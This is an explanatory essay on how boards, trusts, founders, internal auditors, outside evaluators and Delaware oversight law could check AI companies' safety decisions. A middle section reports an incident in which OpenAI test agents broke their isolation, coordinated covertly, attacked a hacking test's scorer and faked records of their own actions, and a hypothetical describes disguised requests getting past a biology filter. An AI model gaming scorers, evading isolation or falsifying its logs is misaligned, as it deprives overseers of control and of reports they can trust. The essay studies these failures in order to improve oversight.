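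If the trustees neglected their own duties, someone else would have to enforce the trust's terms. Under the 2023 agreement, the company could do so, as could groups of stockholders who had held "a sufficient percentage of the company's equity for a sufficient period of time". The published account did not give the percentage or the period. If the rule required 10% for a year, for example, a group would need shares worth $150 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation Reuters expected for the flotation. Very few investors could reach that level, and those most likely to, such as Amazon and Google, also sell Anthropic computing power, so they would have little reason to sue for a slower launch. Members of the public, whom the trust is meant to benefit, do not appear among those who can enforce it.

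### The arguments over Anthropic's design

Anthropic says in its prospectus that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Investors who want higher profits next quarter cannot outvote them, and a hostile buyer cannot easily take over the company. Seven founders share this power, so Dario Amodei needs three of the others to agree with him, unlike a single founder with 50.1% of the votes.

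The founders still have a large financial interest in Anthropic. They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which reduces what they would personally gain from a launch. But they may want the money just as much if they plan to spend it on causes they care about. The founders are also managers, so the three board seats they control and another they influence do not make the board more independent of management.

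Anthropic discloses some of these conflicts to investors. It warns that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other shareholders, and that the founders' votes do not depend on how much of the company they own, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. The company also considers its structure to have no direct precedent among public companies, so there is little record to judge it by.

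Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the trust can hold Anthropic to account on AI safety only up to a point. He is more positive about the company's status as a public benefit corporation. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), he uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought Twitter was worth that Gadinis believes their duty to shareholders would have required them to sell even if they had thought he was the wrong person to police public debate. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to refuse such an offer. They may also be free to accept it, because a benefit to humanity is harder to measure than a share price.

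Roberto Tallarita, a corporate law scholar at Harvard, doubts that any such structure can resist financial pressure for long. AI companies need enormous investments, and he argued in 2023 that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive". Fried and Reiter, who quote him in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026), share his concern but also fear that overseers may do too much.

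### Overseers who answer to nobody

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, also at Harvard, study what they call self-appointed mission guardians, people whom investors did not choose but who can override investors for the sake of a company's mission. They have found only three companies with a sharp conflict between investors and such guardians from the start: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

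When the consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who would choose their own successors and protect the brand's social mission. For two decades the directors settled their disagreements with Unilever in private. Then, in July 2021, they announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli partner's licence. In response, several American states sold Unilever securities and customers began boycotts. The two sides also went to court. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli partner everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the directors had harmed investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted.

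Fortune (2026) argues that Anthropic is the better model because its supermajority rule, a "kill switch", reduces this danger by letting investors dismiss the guardians. But the article also acknowledges that a kill switch makes the guardians more likely to do too little. The article predates Anthropic's prospectus, so it does not cover the founders' new voting power.

Three companies are a very small sample, and a dispute over an ice-cream licence is weak evidence about AI. Fried also discloses that he has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The case still shows why complete independence is a poor goal. Overseers whom nobody can remove may be wrong, stubborn or incompetent, and a company needs a way to replace them that does not depend on whether the chief executive likes their latest decision. Fixed terms work fairly well because a bad overseer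 eventually leaves, but nobody can remove her early over a single vote.

### OpenAI's two boards

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, has formal control of the board of OpenAI's commercial company because it can appoint and remove every director. The company's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general confirms this power. No founder holds a majority of the votes, and investors cannot choose the board.

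However, many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. If one of them voted for a company budget that depended on launching a model in March, and then had to judge for the Foundation whether the company was rushing, she would be reviewing her own decision. Altman, the company's chief executive, has also sat on the board of the non-profit that oversees it since March 2024.

Directors who sit on both boards know the company's plans without having to ask, which makes it harder for managers to withhold information from the Foundation. A completely separate board would be freer to object but might learn of a problem only after the launch.

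OpenAI tries to give its Safety and Security Committee both independence from the company and early access to its plans. The committee's chair, computer scientist Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board. Christiano is a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he can hear about a launch plan early but shares no responsibility for approving it. He has to influence that board through persuasion, because his formal powers come from the Foundation and the committee.

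Christiano has also shown some independence from his colleagues' opinion. In the statement he published on joining, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and described these figures as subjective beliefs. He added that outsiders should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that they can verify. Having said this publicly, he would find it awkward to approve a risky launch quietly, though his fellow directors can still outvote him.

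The Foundation also owned 26% of the company after the 2025 restructuring, so a launch delay that lowered OpenAI's value would leave the charity with less to give away. Even a director with no shares could therefore see an unselfish reason to launch. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

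A future stock market listing could put more pressure on the arrangement. Fried told Fortune he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement because investors disliked the structure.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's earlier board had even fewer ties to investors. On 17 November 2023, four of its six members used the board's strongest power and voted to dismiss Altman. The four were Sutskever, Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chair, and he resigned the same day.

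OpenAI's directors had the legal right to do this. They controlled the business through the non-profit and had no duty to increase investors' profits, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains. Microsoft, the main investor, had no seat on the board.

Microsoft, which had money, computers and jobs to offer, announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman and made clear that colleagues could follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many held valuable equity, some of which they could have sold in a planned share sale that valued the company at more than $80 billion. Three days after voting to dismiss Altman, Sutskever signed the letter too and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman returned, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who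 had dismissed him to keep his seat.

The board could fire Altman but could not make the staff stay. If they had left, the directors would have controlled a company with valuable software and hardly anybody to develop it. The power to remove a chief executive is much weaker when employees can leave with him and an investor is ready to hire them.

The directors weakened their own position by giving employees almost no explanation, telling Microsoft only shortly before the announcement, and going through two interim chief executives in three days. Their defeat therefore does not show that staff and investors will always defeat a board. Employees might have been more willing to accept the decision if they had seen the evidence. They probably also had motives besides money, since many of them liked Altman and feared that the company would collapse.

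The episode is also imperfect evidence about safety oversight. According to Fried and Reiter, safety concerns apparently contributed to the dismissal, while the WilmerHale review attributed it to a breakdown in trust. Either way, the directors were not trying to stop a particular model. Delaying a release by three weeks would threaten employees' jobs and shares far less than suddenly losing their chief executive, so they would have less reason to revolt. This is an argument for also giving overseers smaller powers, such as ordering further tests or halting one release. A board whose only serious option is to dismiss the chief executive may wait too long to use it, and may be able to try it only once.

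Anthropic's investors and customers spent that weekend asking whether the same thing could happen there. Brian Israel, its general counsel, told them it could not. In TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, a spokesperson said the trust had no power to remove the chief executive or any other employee. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic about the design, thought a similar crisis was possible. The trust can choose directors, who can dismiss a chief executive.

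In 2023, OpenAI's employees overturned a decision by its overseers by threatening to resign. If Mowshowitz has read the prospectus correctly, Anthropic's formal structure lets its employees and founders do something similar by voting. This may prevent similar chaos, but it also gives the final say to people who own shares in the company or work for the managers whom the trust is supposed to check.

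### Founder control at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, holds about 60% of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each, which puts him in the same position as the founder in the thought experiment. Independent directors can question him, ask for information and resign in public, but they cannot count on keeping their seats if he wants them gone. Other shareholders can do little to help them. According to The Straits Times, Meta resisted for years activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, before it agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns.

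At Alphabet, Google's parent company, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a little more than half of the votes. Neither has a majority alone, and neither is chief executive. A director could therefore oppose management to delay a model and still keep her seat, unless the two founders united against her. Alphabet's directors have more freedom to do so than Meta's, but that freedom depends on the founders' views and how closely they follow the company. The directors on Google's AGI Futures Council also depend on this founder-dominated vote for their seats.

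SpaceX, which now owns xAI, concentrated power in Elon Musk when it went public in 2026. Musk is also its chief executive, so a director who opposes management opposes the controlling shareholder too.

Even at such a company, an independent committee can find facts the founder does not know, and its written objection may later matter to a court or a regulator. But unless the founder gives up the power to replace its members, the committee is only an adviser with good access.

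In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, forced Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, to give up sole control over the company's privacy decisions. To settle the commission's privacy case, Facebook (now Meta) paid $5 billion and agreed to set up a privacy committee of independent directors. A separate independent committee would nominate the members, and only a supermajority could dismiss them. In 2023 the commission accused Meta of failing to comply fully with the settlement order, which the company disputed.

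A safety committee could have the same protection. Requiring a two-thirds vote to remove members would stop a founder with 60% of the votes from removing them alone, but not a founder with 70%. The company would also have to require a two-thirds vote to change the rule itself, or the founder could repeal it and then dismiss the committee.

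## Internal auditors and outside evaluators

Even a director whom no founder can dismiss has to find out whether the company's safeguards work. She works part-time, cannot run tests, and hears mostly from managers who want to launch the company's models. Internal auditors, who work for the company but answer to the board, can check what those managers tell her. External evaluators can test the models and, if the company lets them, examine its controls.

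### The three lines model

Many large companies, and nearly all banks, divide their work on risk using the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, published the best-known version in 2013 and revised it in 2020. The first line makes the product and manages its risks. The second line gives expert help to the first and challenges its work. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes who would do each job at an AI company.

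Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary company with the model charter, sells an AI model capable enough in biology to help someone make a dangerous virus. Larkfield adds a filter that should block at least 98% of requests for such help.

The safeguards team is the first line. It builds the filter, keeps it running and remains responsible if it fails. In March the team tests the filter on 1,000 dangerous requests. The filter blocks 985, so the team reports a block rate of 98.5%.

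The risk team, the second line, asks where the 1,000 requests came from and learns that the safeguards team wrote most of them itself, as single, direct questions. The risk team's biologists write 200 new requests that spread a question over several messages or disguise it as homework. The filter blocks only 172 of these, or 86%. The safeguards team retrains the filter until it passes the harder test as well.

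In June the internal auditors, the third line, check the logs to see whether the filter has been running on every route to the model. They find that in April the sales department switched it off for one large customer, a drug company, without anyone's approval. The risk team knew, but thought the exemption was the sales department's decision. The auditors report both failures to the board safety committee and check three months later whether managers have corrected them.

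By June, Larkfield had a good filter, but one of its customers was without it. More tests of the filter would not have revealed this, because the fault was in how the company used it.

### Schuett's case for internal audit

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly as developers make models larger, and that testers cannot look for all of them. Once a model is in use, people find ways around its safeguards, and others may steal or copy it. A mistake in managing these risks may therefore be impossible to undo.

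Such mistakes are also likely. Many of the risks have no precedent, so developers must rely on forecasts rather than records of past accidents, and their methods look much less mature than those of the nuclear and aviation industries. The people who apply these methods also have reasons to miss their flaws, since researchers often test models they built themselves, and a company that finds its safeguards inadequate may have to accept an expensive pause.

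The board should catch these mistakes, but it relies on executives for information. Schuett concludes that directors need a second source inside the company. A chief risk officer reports to them on how large the risk is, and the head of internal audit tells them how reliable that report is.

The argument also depends on the premise that nobody at these companies already does the job. Schuett based this premise on public information and acknowledged that some companies might have undisclosed arrangements. The premise is weaker for Google and Microsoft, which have had internal audit teams for years, although he thought big technology companies' teams often neglected AI's risks to society.

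Internal auditors could ask why a company had never tested for a particular ability, or sit in on the meetings where staff interpret worrying results. They could hire hackers to attack the company's security, and check whether staff follow the safety framework in substance or only in form. Schuett would also let them receive whistleblowers' complaints, because they are independent of management but still bound by the company's confidentiality. He acknowledges that this is not a typical task for auditors.

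One objection is that hardly anyone knows both auditing and frontier AI. Schuett answers that big technology companies can teach their auditors about AI, while smaller laboratories can teach AI specialists to audit. Auditors also need something to check against, and he concedes that no audit method for frontier AI exists yet. For now they can use the company's own safety framework. This works tolerably well if the framework sets out who must do what and by when, but an auditor would find almost nothing to check in one as vague as xAI's.

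Critics also fear that the three lines model gives false assurance. People in each line may relax because two other lines are watching, or, in a phrase Schuett quotes, "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". He replies that such failures come mostly from how companies set up the model and whom they appoint, but this reply can excuse any failure. He found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk.

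Some evidence supports internal audit on its own. In a survey of audit chiefs at 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units in the same company. However, managers would give the same answers if the audits had falsely reassured them. Other studies are more encouraging and link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but fraud is much easier to recognise than an inadequate test for bioweapons skills.

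Auditing also takes time. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its risk assessment, which might have delayed the launch by more weeks or months. He argues that rushing can cost more than a delay, and notes that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This is a poor example, because auditors of risk controls would probably not have caught a wrong answer in a demonstration. A better reply is that most of the delay comes from finding faults late, and auditors who work all year can find them well before a launch.

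Senior managers may find informal ways to influence internal auditors. Schuett would use outside auditors to complement internal ones, but thinks they cannot replace them because outsiders lack context, see the company only at intervals, and may never see sensitive research. A company can also hire an outside firm to do the internal auditors' work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats this as a choice between protecting secrets and keeping auditors independent. It also discusses how often audits should take place, since frequent audits annoy staff and rare ones go out of date. At a company that releases a new model every few months, a yearly audit would describe safeguards that engineers have already replaced.

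### Testing a model and auditing a company

A model test measures what a model can do or how well a safeguard withstands attack, while an audit of controls checks whether the company does what it has promised. A company can do well on one and badly on the other.

The model test that led to the Hugging Face break-in relied on isolating the agents from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that this control failed because the agents could all install software from the same internal store, which did not keep its users apart. The agents noticed one another's activity and began to leave messages there. No score on the hacking test would have revealed the weakness, but an auditor who asked the engineers to demonstrate that two agents could not communicate might have found it.

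A safety council needs both kinds of evidence, in different proportions for different decisions.

| The council's decision | From a model test | From an audit of controls |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model crossed a danger threshold? | What it can do with its safeguards off | Whether testers ran every planned test and passed on all the results |
| Are the safeguards good enough for release? | How often skilled attackers get past them | Whether they run on every product and for every customer |
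| May staff use the model internally? | How it behaves with tools and on long tasks | Who has access, and whether the monitoring works |
| May a stopped training run restart? | Whether the dangerous behaviour has gone | Whether engineers have made the promised repairs |

The model test matters most for the first decision, because even a perfectly run company may have a dangerous model. For a decision to restart, the audit matters at least as much as the test, because the danger often comes from the conditions around the model that let it escape.

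The two also work to different timetables. Testers can examine a new model in the weeks before a launch, but nobody can properly audit a company's access controls in the five working days that Larkfield's managers have to send their papers to the council. Auditors therefore need to check the permanent controls in advance so that the council has a recent report when it meets.

### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

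Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, together with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the break-in. The original plan was for two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August after they pointed out gaps in the data. They published their report on 26 August.

Wijk and colleagues received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. For the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators then drew 100 messages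 at random and looked for the transcript each one came from. From this they estimated that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Any auditor who has to accept evidence that a company selected could use the same check.

The investigators could not question the research model that made up about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had shut it down. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request data and rely on the company to find it.

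Their agreement with OpenAI covered 26 June to 13 July, although almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. It left out the message boards that agents had used during training since May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty. According to the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, apart from any removals noted in the text.

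Many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, far more than three people could read, so the investigators had OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. About 5% of the attackers had also been instances of this model. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule it out. Auditors who rely on the audited company's own model to sort the evidence therefore risk being misled by it.

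The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the hacking test's automatic scorer worked. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked parts of the record of their own actions. All the fakes they noticed were small trials.

The outside evaluators reached no verdict on OpenAI's controls. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of its own inquiry and its plans for repairs. The evaluators thought the filters against hacking, which OpenAI had switched off for the test, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not investigate this. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could use the report to understand why the agents behaved as they did, but it would also have needed an audit to decide whether such tests could safely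 restart.

METR wants future investigations to go further. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a full investigation would trace the misbehaviour back to the training that caused it and judge whether the company's planned remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States, and called for a law requiring this after serious incidents if companies refused.

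The comparison with crash investigators is fair on editorial control, since a company that has just had an accident should not edit the account of it. But crash investigators have legal powers, large staffs and decades of experience, whereas METR and Redwood worked by invitation and had six days. They still obtained a great deal within those limits, and they described the limits fully enough for readers to judge the findings.

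### Employee-like access

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to placing outside evaluators inside the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Korbak and colleagues describe this as a promise of "ongoing, employee-like access" for independent evaluators.

Evaluators with such access would not need to negotiate a list of questions after each accident. If someone from METR had been at OpenAI in May, they might have heard about the first unauthorised message boards when staff discovered them, and could have asked what the company was doing about them.

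Anthropic has since brought in staff from METR. OpenAI was slower. Almost four weeks after Altman's promise, its contracts with outside assessors were still not quite ready. Korbak and his colleagues feared the company might use their dismissals to justify ending or narrowing its work with METR. Even if OpenAI keeps the promise, an evaluator with a staff pass will learn little from employees who think talking to her could get them fired.

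Both promises leave room for exceptions. Anthropic's exception for model design is understandable, because that information would be very valuable to a rival. But a design change may make a model harder to monitor, and an evaluator who isn't allowed to ask about design would have to infer the change from its effects.

"Employee-like" is also an ambiguous standard. Employees see a lot, but their employer can dismiss them and forbid them to publish. Outside evaluators need the same access without depending on the company in these ways. They would have this if their contracts ran for a fixed term, gave them a direct route to the board safety committee, and let them publish their conclusions after removing trade secrets and details that would help an attacker.

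### When the audited company pays

If a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor knows she may lose the next contract over an unwelcome report. METR avoids part of this problem by taking no payment for such assessments, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the Hugging Face data.

But METR also depends on companies for access. Wijk and colleagues write that they worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting investigators after future incidents, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An evaluator that takes no money can still lose access, which may be worth more than a fee in this field.

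Economists have tested what happens when the audited company no longer chooses or pays its auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, a court had required many polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit from a private firm. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certificate every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certificate for false reports. Yet plants could buy an audit for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $210 to $320), when the measurements alone should have cost 20,000 to 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking the measurements.

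*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment run with the state's pollution regulator on 473 plants, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new audit system and left the rest in the old one for comparison. In 2009 and 2010, they randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the new system and paid the auditors from a central fund, initially 45,000 rupees per plant. Engineers from other institutions repeated the measurements after a random 20% of audit visits, usually within about a week. In the second year, the most accurate third of auditors received 52,500 rupees and the least accurate third 35,000.

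Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of readings for soot and dust as just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it). When independent engineers measured the same pollutant, only 19% of readings fell in that range, and most of the rest were higher. Under the new system, the auditors' figure dropped to 39%, against 14% in the repeat measurements, so they still made the plants look cleaner than they were, but much less so. Across the pollutants, auditors were 80% less likely to submit a false reading, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research centre that ran the project.

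The plants also cut their emissions, by 28% according to J-PAL. One measure of organic waste in water fell from about 300 to 150 milligrams per litre. Duflo and colleagues estimated that proper audits and repeat measurements added about $580 per plant per year in costs. They valued the reduction in pollution at more than $7,000 per plant, but considered that figure too uncertain to prove a net benefit to society.

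The same researchers also tested more frequent government inspections. Plants in this group received 3.1 inspections a year instead of 1.4, and more citations for violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in their pollution. The extra inspections rarely led to costly penalties, and more checking may achieve little without costly consequences.

This is unusually good evidence for a question about governance, because plants were randomly assigned to the new system. It cannot show which reform produced the benefit, since the researchers changed the choice of auditor, the source of the money and the repeat measurements all at once. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a report by 3ie, which funded the study, states that Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors and fixed fees in 2015, but still had no on-site repeat measurements in 2019.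 It is not known how much of the benefit this partial reform produces.

### What AI companies could copy from Gujarat

The central fund would be the easiest part to copy. Each AI company could pay a fixed sum into a pool, and a public body could pay the evaluators from it. The industry's planned standards body could also hold the money, provided the companies did not control it. An Illinois law and the White House accord of September 2026 both call for audits, so someone will soon have to decide who pays for them.

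Random assignment is harder with AI evaluators than it was with auditors in Gujarat, where more certified auditors volunteered than the experiment could use. Very few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and some of them specialise in one subject, such as hacking or biology. If only three could do the work, a company would know that it would be evaluated by each of them again soon, and could offer all three other contracts in the meantime. A public body could still choose the evaluator instead of the company, but it would also have to ban evaluators from consulting for companies they might examine.

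The accuracy bonus depends on knowing the right answer. Soot has a unit of measurement and a legal limit, and a second engineer can sample the same chimney a week later. Dangerous AI abilities have no settled measure. Two honest teams can get different results from the same model because one writes better prompts or gives the model better tools, so a bonus for agreeing with the second team might teach evaluators to copy one another. Repeating part of the work can still show whether an evaluator ran the tests she reported and whether the same settings produce the same results.

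Audits of controls suit the Gujarat approach better than model tests do. Two auditors with the same logs should agree on whether Larkfield's filter was running for every customer in April, because that is a matter of fact.

It might help to test evaluators by having an AI company train a model with a hidden flaw, keep it in a secure environment, and see whether they find it. The economist David Rahman proposed checking a monitor by secretly changing what she is supposed to monitor, for example by slipping $20 into a cash register to see whether the cashier reports a surplus. This was impractical in Gujarat because, as Duflo and colleagues point out, a regulator could hardly ask factories to pollute more to test the auditors. With a deliberately flawed model, the evaluators' findings could be checked against a known answer, although skill at finding deliberate flaws might not carry over to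 unplanned ones.

Plants in Gujarat cleaned up because an accurate report could lead the regulator to fine them or even close them. An AI evaluator's report often goes only to the company, whose managers may not act on it. To have a similar effect, it would also have to reach a body that can impose consequences, such as a board committee that can halt a release or a regulator that can issue fines.

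## What the law expects of a board of directors

In the United States, directors' legal duty to act on problems, such as those an auditor reports, comes mainly from court decisions in Delaware, where Anthropic, OpenAI's commercial company and most other large American companies are incorporated. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports serious problems to them, and they must respond to its warnings. Directors who breach this oversight duty may have to pay the company damages.

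When directors' neglect costs a company money, the claim belongs to the company, and its board normally decides whether to sue. Because directors are unlikely to sue themselves, shareholders can bring a "derivative" suit on the company's behalf. They must persuade a judge that the board cannot decide impartially, usually because most directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. They have to support this with specific facts before they can question anyone under oath, and most oversight suits fail at this stage.

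### Caremark and Stone

Caremark International, a health-care company, had contracts with doctors who referred patients to it. American law forbids companies to pay for referrals of patients on the public Medicare and Medicaid programmes. Caremark pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. Shareholders sued the directors, and the two sides settled for little more than promises of better compliance. Chancellor William Allen of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes, approved the settlement in 1996 because he thought the shareholders would probably have lost.

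Allen also wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure their company has a reporting system. Only "a sustained or systematic failure" to exercise oversight would make them liable. He called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Employees of AmSouth, an Alabama bank, had failed to report suspicious transactions by two men running a fraudulent investment scheme, and the bank paid $50 million in fines and penalties. The court held that directors are liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. Either way, they must have known that they were not doing their duty. AmSouth had compliance staff who reported regularly to the board, so the court dismissed the suit, even though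 the reporting system had failed in this case.

*Stone* also classed a failure of oversight as disloyalty rather than carelessness. Most Delaware companies exempt their directors from damages for carelessness, but they cannot do so for disloyalty or bad faith.

### Marchand and the ice cream factory

Directors won nearly all oversight cases until 2019. In 2015, ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries infected customers with listeria bacteria, and three people died. The company recalled all its products, closed its factories and laid off more than a third of its staff.

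In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit against Blue Bell's directors proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. Blue Bell had food safety manuals and government inspections, but the court said these were part of management and not a system through which the board itself monitored safety. No board committee dealt with food safety, no rule required managers to report on it, and the minutes showed no regular discussion of it. Managers had received warnings about contamination and had passed only the better news to the board.

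Judges have since applied the reasoning to a biopharmaceutical company that failed to comply with drug regulations and to a car parts company with poor financial reporting, according to *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight*, a commentary by the law firm Sidley.

### What Boeing's board did not have

On 29 October 2018 a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A second crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the death toll to 346. In both cases flight-control software called MCAS had pushed the nose down because of a reading from a single faulty sensor. Shareholders sued, and in 2021 the judge, Morgan Zurn, allowed their claim against the directors to go ahead (*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*).

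At this stage a judge has to accept the shareholders' specific allegations as true. The table lists what Zurn found missing and what the shareholders alleged Boeing had instead.

| Missing from the board | What Boeing had |
|---|---|
| A committee responsible for aircraft safety | Five committees whose charters did not mention it; the audit committee dealt mainly with financial risks |
| Regular discussion of aircraft safety | Meetings about production, cost and sales. Three people present when the board approved the 737 MAX in 2011 recalled no director asking whether larger engines would be safe |
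| A rule that managers report on safety | Updates that the chief executive sent when he chose to |
| A route for employees' safety complaints | An internal review board that middle managers ran and that had no link to the directors |
| Bad news | Favourable news only. In 2018 a manager at the factory wrote that he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane", and the directors never heard of it |

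The directors did little more after the first crash. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, took a week to email them about it, and told them the fleet was safe. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, had estimated that without a fix the fleet would average one fatal crash every two to three years. Attendance at the board's first call about the accident was optional. In February 2019 the directors decided to delay their own investigation, and the second aircraft crashed the following month.

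Zurn concluded that the shareholders had adequately alleged both failures described in *Stone*. They alleged that the board had no reporting system for aircraft safety before the first crash, and that afterwards the directors ignored a red flag, meaning a warning clear enough to require action. She also found evidence that the directors knew they had fallen short. Five days after the second crash, one director suggested devoting a whole board meeting to quality, and described how another board he had sat on opened its meetings.

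The directors argued that they had monitored safety by following the FAA's certification of the aircraft. Zurn rejected this because they had followed the certification to learn when they could start selling. An AI company's board should therefore be wary of treating a good result from a government testing institute as a substitute for asking its own questions.

Boeing's directors settled in November 2021, before trial, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. In *Director Defendants’ Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, they had stressed that Zurn had seen only a partial record and said they were confident that the full one would help them.

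### The settlement and the second lawsuit

The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million under the settlement. By 2020 the company had put its costs from the crashes at more than $22 billion, so the payment covered about 1% of them. The changes to the board may have mattered more. They included an independent Aerospace Safety Committee and a safety organisation that reports to both the committee and the chief engineer (Morgan Zurn, 2026, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*). At least three directors needed experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. Boeing also had to separate the jobs of chair and chief executive and report regularly to the board on safety.

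On 5 January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet over Oregon. Eight people suffered minor injuries. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and not put the bolts back. They made no record of the removal, and nobody inspected the finished work. The FAA later audited Boeing and its supplier and alleged 97 breaches of its requirements. Shareholders sued again, and on 13 August 2026 Zurn dismissed the case.

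Boeing's new committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting. The shareholders filled 95 pages with reports the directors had received, and argued that nearly all of them were red flags. Zurn quoted the directors' reply that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", and thought the shareholders' argument would turn good reporting into evidence of disloyalty.

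Zurn's reasons show how little a board needs to do once it has a working system. Boeing's managers had told the directors in 2022 and 2023 that workers were certifying steps incorrectly, and that efforts to stop this had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Zurn did not consider this a red flag, because the managers were still working on the problem. The FAA had also sent Boeing formal notices about how it recorded the removal of parts, an issue close to what went wrong with the door plug. But the shareholders could not show that the directors knew what the notices were about.

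That second point gives directors a reason not to ask what is in such a notice. Asking may give them a duty to act on it, and they are safer in court if they have read only that the notice exists. A director who avoided the details on purpose might still be acting in bad faith, but shareholders would find her motive hard to prove.

Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, partners at a law firm that defended the directors, emphasise how much deference the ruling gives to boards. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026), another law firm's memorandum, points out that the board had agreed to slow production to improve quality and safety. A record of such a decision is strong evidence of good faith, and an AI company's board could create one by delaying a launch for the same reasons.

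### Officers and the McDonald's case

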